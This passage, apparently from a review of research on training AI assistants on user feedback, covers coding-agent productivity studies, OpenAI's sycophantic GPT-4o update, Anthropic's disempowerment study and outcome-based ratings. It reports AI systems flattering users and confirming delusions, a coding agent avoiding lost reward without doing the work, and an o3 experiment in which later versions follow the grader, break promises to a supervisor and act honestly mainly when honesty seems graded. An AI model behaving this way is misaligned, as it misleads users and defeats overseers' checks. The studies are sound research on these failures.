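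Warnings aren't confirmed bugs, and much of their increase came from the projects having more code. The rise in complexity is a stronger finding, because complexity was still about 9 percent higher than in comparable projects after He and colleagues allowed for size and speed of development. In their models, extra warnings and complexity also appear to slow later work. This slowdown alone probably doesn't explain why the early gain disappeared, since complexity would have had to triple to cancel it. He and colleagues think that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

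*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports more recent data from Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams' records. Faros followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but bugs per developer and incidents per *pull request* (a proposed change that colleagues review before adding it to the project) had both grown several times faster than output. Faros had no randomised comparison group, and the teams may also have taken on harder projects or recorded bugs more thoroughly. Even so, the rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers filter out most faulty code when they choose what to accept.

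### Whether it saves time

In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR had 16 developers list 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Most used Cursor with models from Anthropic. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

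The recordings and surveys help to explain the difference. Developers accepted less than 44 percent of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code, so accepting a suggestion could lead to a lot more work. The developers also had an average of five years' experience with their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code, so they knew much that the AI didn't. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to beginners or small new projects. But the result does show that users can be satisfied with a tool that slows them down. In that case, rewarding the tool for satisfying them would also reward it for slowing them down.

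METR tried to repeat the experiment later that year with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates for the effect of AI on the time a task takes:

| Trial and developers | Change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

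METR considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because the trial had its own selection problem. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. The missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most, so METR believes the real speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

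People report much higher figures when asked about their own productivity. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both can be true, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard they would otherwise have done without. METR also suspects exaggeration. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

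METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. Participants in this pilot were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and had eight working hours to speed up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers only one task and doesn't measure how fast anyone would have been without AI. But such a large improvement between two recent models makes the slowdown of early 2025 a poor guide to current tools.

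A company can write code faster without finishing more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms from 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Completed work items rose only slightly, the rise was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12 percent. The work items didn't seem to get larger. Reviews took longer, attracted more comments and more often led to revisions, so colleagues probably spent part of the time that programmers saved on checking their code.

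Composer's reward depends on users' reactions, and a user who gets code quickly and submits it for review may be satisfied even if a colleague then loses an hour finding the mistakes. The same Cursor report on users' behaviour says that companies merged 39 percent more pull requests after its agent became the default. Merged code has at least passed whatever review the company requires, so merging is better evidence of useful code than one user's acceptance. But the number of merges doesn't measure useful results, because a firm can merge more changes without completing more work.

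### Feedback on longer tasks

When Jackson and colleagues described Composer's live training, most interactions were short and feedback usually arrived within an hour of an edit. They expected agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work they could try out, rather than intermediate edits that may look odd but be necessary.

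Rarer feedback makes learning noisier. If a company used to get 100,000 reactions a day and now gets 5,000 verdicts on finished tasks, the random error in an average is about 4.5 times as large, other things being equal. The company also has more difficulty telling which of an agent's many steps deserves the credit. The Composer 2 report describes giving the final reward to everything the model wrote during the task, including its summaries of its own earlier work. A harmful step in a successful task therefore gets a positive reward too. This should even out over many tasks, because harmful steps make success less likely, but it takes more data.

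Frequent releases also make it harder to learn from long tasks. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five hours, the user's reaction to the result comes after the version that started the task has been replaced. Cursor would have to release less often or train partly on data from an older version. Jackson and colleagues say that using older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

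A user who delegates eight hours of work may also read less of the resulting code than one who approves each edit. The user's verdict would then depend more on whether the program seems to work, and the extra complexity that He and colleagues measured would be noticed only when someone had to change the code months later.

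## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a job or a partner usually rates the reply before knowing how the advice will turn out, whereas a user of a coding assistant can run the code first. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to ChatGPT's training. The new version flattered people and encouraged them in bad ideas, and OpenAI had to withdraw it within days.

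### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Sycophancy is flattery and unwarranted agreement by a chat assistant. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal replies, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weights given to these signals affect what the model learns.

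The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can together reward flattery over honesty. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, and a new signal scores the flattering reply 0.3 points higher. If the new signal gets a quarter of the total weight, the honest reply still leads by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If a second new signal with the same 0.3-point gap takes another quarter, the flattering reply leads by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. A team that tested each change separately would find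 the honest reply ahead both times.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert staff who tried the model felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward, because both relied heavily on users' immediate reactions.

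The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

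OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to give more weight to its testers' impressions, and to block a launch for bad behaviour even if A/B results were good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities.

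### What a thumbs-up leaves out

A rating of a single reply is bandit feedback, because it covers only the reply the user was shown. OpenAI also asks some users to compare two replies side by side, which provides more information, but these users still choose before acting on either reply. Feedback comes only from users who choose to give it, and they may differ from those who don't. Other people affected by the advice, such as the user's partner or employees, can't rate it.

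Suppose two versions of an assistant each advise 1,000 people who are thinking of ending a friendship after a quarrel. One asks about the friend's side of the story, and the other tells users they deserve better.

| | Balanced version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who rate the reply | 100 | 100 |
| Thumbs up | 70 | 85 |
| Users who end the friendship | 200 | 500 |
| Users who regret their decision a month later | 80 | 260 |

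If a thumbs-up is worth 1 point and a thumbs-down −1, the balanced version averages 0.40 and the flattering one 0.70, so training on these ratings favours flattery. The company has no record of the last two rows. The 180 additional people with regrets may blame themselves or the friend, and few will go back to an old conversation to change their rating. Another 300 friends have lost a friend and may never learn that an assistant was involved.

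Experiments have found a milder version of this pattern. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Users of the flattering assistant found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, and they spent no less time with other people. The effect could be smaller still in ordinary use, because the experiment used topics in which the user was considering something unwise.

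The emotional benefit may not last either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which an assistant designed to seek a relationship with users improved their mood during conversations. The improvement shrank with repetition, and users' psychological health did not benefit.

Evidence on how flattering assistants affect third parties is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and others, in which a single conversation with a flattering assistant made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. In an additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, the flattering assistant did not lead users to blame the other person more than a neutral assistant did.

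### Approval ratings of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same tension in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They studied three kinds of "disempowerment", in which a conversation leaves users with false beliefs about reality, replaces their moral judgements with the assistant's, or leads them to act against their own values. A transcript seldom reveals a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a user who asks Claude to write every message to a romantic partner, and sends each one unchanged, has handed over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

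One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of potential. When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, more than 95 percent were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, especially since the analysis counts "moderate" conversations but not "mild" ones, so a one-level difference can change whether a conversation is counted.

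Severe cases were rare. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, the most common severe kind, potential distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent. In some of these, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those on software development.

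To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than the sample as a whole.

However, approval was well below the baseline when the transcript suggested that users had actually acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that were not their own. Some, for instance, had sent a message that Claude wrote and came back to say it didn't sound like them. Approval was still above the baseline when users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't know that the beliefs were false.

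This is weak evidence that ratings work once people see the consequences, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation would also be missing from these cases.

The higher approval is also hard to interpret. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of conversations in which Claude endorses their suspicions about a colleague, compared with 70 percent of all conversations. People who confide in an assistant may be more generous with their ratings, so the same users might have approved of 85 percent if Claude had been more sceptical. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how users would have rated different responses. They also point out that each rating covers a whole conversation,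 that people who leave ratings aren't typical of all users, and that the study covers only Claude. The randomised experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues partly makes up for the missing comparison between responses.

Many companies train a *preference model* to predict which of several replies people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best of a growing number of replies. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. On these artificial prompts, the preference model neither rewarded disempowerment, as users' ratings seem to, nor discouraged it.

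### Models that follow the grader

A company can also replace users with an automated grader, but a model may then learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing what people want. Cursor's coding agent found ways to avoid losing reward without doing the work its users had asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined whether this tendency grows during reinforcement learning. OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research ran the experiment on four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

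A model that tries to satisfy its users behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its grader if the grader rewards what users prefer. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If each copy writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader.

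If the documents had described only the grader and not the users, a model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing and adopted the style for their sake. A capable model might also have recognised a test and acted accordingly if the researchers had stated the preferences in the prompt instead of the documents.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more strongly, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the conflict was between two of those three instead, the results changed much less during training, so the increase seems specific to the grader.

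The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the job only by using it. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
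|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87 percent even before seeing any documents. The large change came from documents about a grader that rewards honesty. So a model of this kind may behave well when it has evidence that someone is grading honesty, and badly otherwise.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about flattery. It involved no chat ratings, and its tasks were mostly short programming exercises. The trend was weak or uncertain on some of them. All four versions came from a single training run without the safety training that a released model would get. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, although Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between the documents can't explain a trend across versions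 that all saw the same ones. The results also don't show why a model follows its grader, because a model that pursues reward for its own sake could behave the same way as one that pursues it for some further purpose.

### Ratings after the outcome

The most direct remedy for premature ratings is to ask people later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with shopping assistants. They trained one assistant on ratings made straight after the conversation and another on ratings made after the rater had learned something about how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. Two hundred people then tried one assistant or the other:

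| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test of immediate satisfaction would have shown almost no difference between the two. Immediate ratings rewarded appealing but false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution.

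It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but a simulator's prediction of how a quarrel will end could be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors give the assistant no incentive to deceive, provided that the simulator doesn't have access to what the assistant said. But a simulator that wrongly predicted that most estranged friends would make up would still reward bad advice.

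Companies could instead ask real users about real outcomes. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. About 95 percent answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later. Three-quarters of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. Ordinary users would probably answer less often than these recruited participants.

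Even so, a company with hundreds of millions of users needs only a small fraction of them to reply. In the example of the quarrelling friends, if the company asked 100 random users of each version a month later, about 8 in one group and 26 in the other would report regrets, a bigger difference than chance would explain. The company would need about 400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Such surveys are better for choosing between two versions than for training individual replies, because how someone's month went is a very noisy measure of one piece of advice. The company would also have to delay each release until the answers came in.

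Users' long-term satisfaction with an assistant is not a fully reliable measure of whether it benefits them. In the three-week experiment, people with the flattering assistant felt increasingly understood by it but were less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group. A company that asked them after three weeks how they liked the assistant would still have favoured flattery, so it would have to ask about their lives instead. Even that would miss some harm, because a user whom the assistant has convinced of a conspiracy theory may be grateful for it a month later.

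### Rewards and tests that don't depend on users

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training in which users play no direct part in the scoring. The company first measured sycophancy by having a Claude model review about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The model checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under pressure and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as common when the user had objected to something Claude said.

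Anthropic then invented relationship problems in which the user pushes back in similar ways. For each problem, Claude wrote two replies, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. To test the next models, the company had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as though the earlier replies were their own. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Many things change between models, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new training.

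OpenAI had no direct test of this kind when it released its April update. Such a test can be run without waiting for outcomes, but the grader, like Claude, has only the user's account of a quarrel. It can therefore detect whether Claude gave in under pressure, but not whether the user was right. The grader and the assistant may also miss the same things when both are versions of Claude. The o3 results suggest that a model trained against such a grader could learn to avoid flattery mainly where a check seems likely. Anthropic plans to interview people after they have received guidance, which would provide evidence that doesn't come from another model.

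### How far to trust users' judgement

Replacing users' ratings gives somebody else more power to decide what is good for users. Users know their own circumstances better than a company does, and many notice flattery without help. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately weak ideas or asking about their own work while pretending to be someone else. Others compared its answers with those of rival assistants or instructed it to be more critical. People dealing with trauma or isolation often wanted affirmation and said it helped them. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake.

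Sharma and colleagues worry about training on users' approval, but they also hold that people must discover their own values, and that an assistant that imposes its makers' idea of good values can also disempower people. Users' reactions also help reveal faults. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals it was monitoring when it recognised the problem with GPT-4o.

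But most people who discuss flattery on Reddit have already noticed it. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Offering a choice of personalities, as OpenAI promised, would therefore leave many people with a flattering assistant. Protecting only a vulnerable minority wouldn't be enough either, since the effects in these experiments weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties.

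Deferring to users is easiest to justify on matters of tone. A grieving person who wants comfort instead of criticism is making a reasonable choice, and a company has little basis for overruling it. Deferring is much harder to justify when users' approval depends on a false belief. A man who wrongly thinks his colleagues are spying on him may like a reply that agrees, but only because he believes it, and the colleagues he then confronts had no part in rating it. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between these cases. A company could let users choose how warmly the assistant speaks to them, and use something other than their approval to judge its claims about facts and other people.
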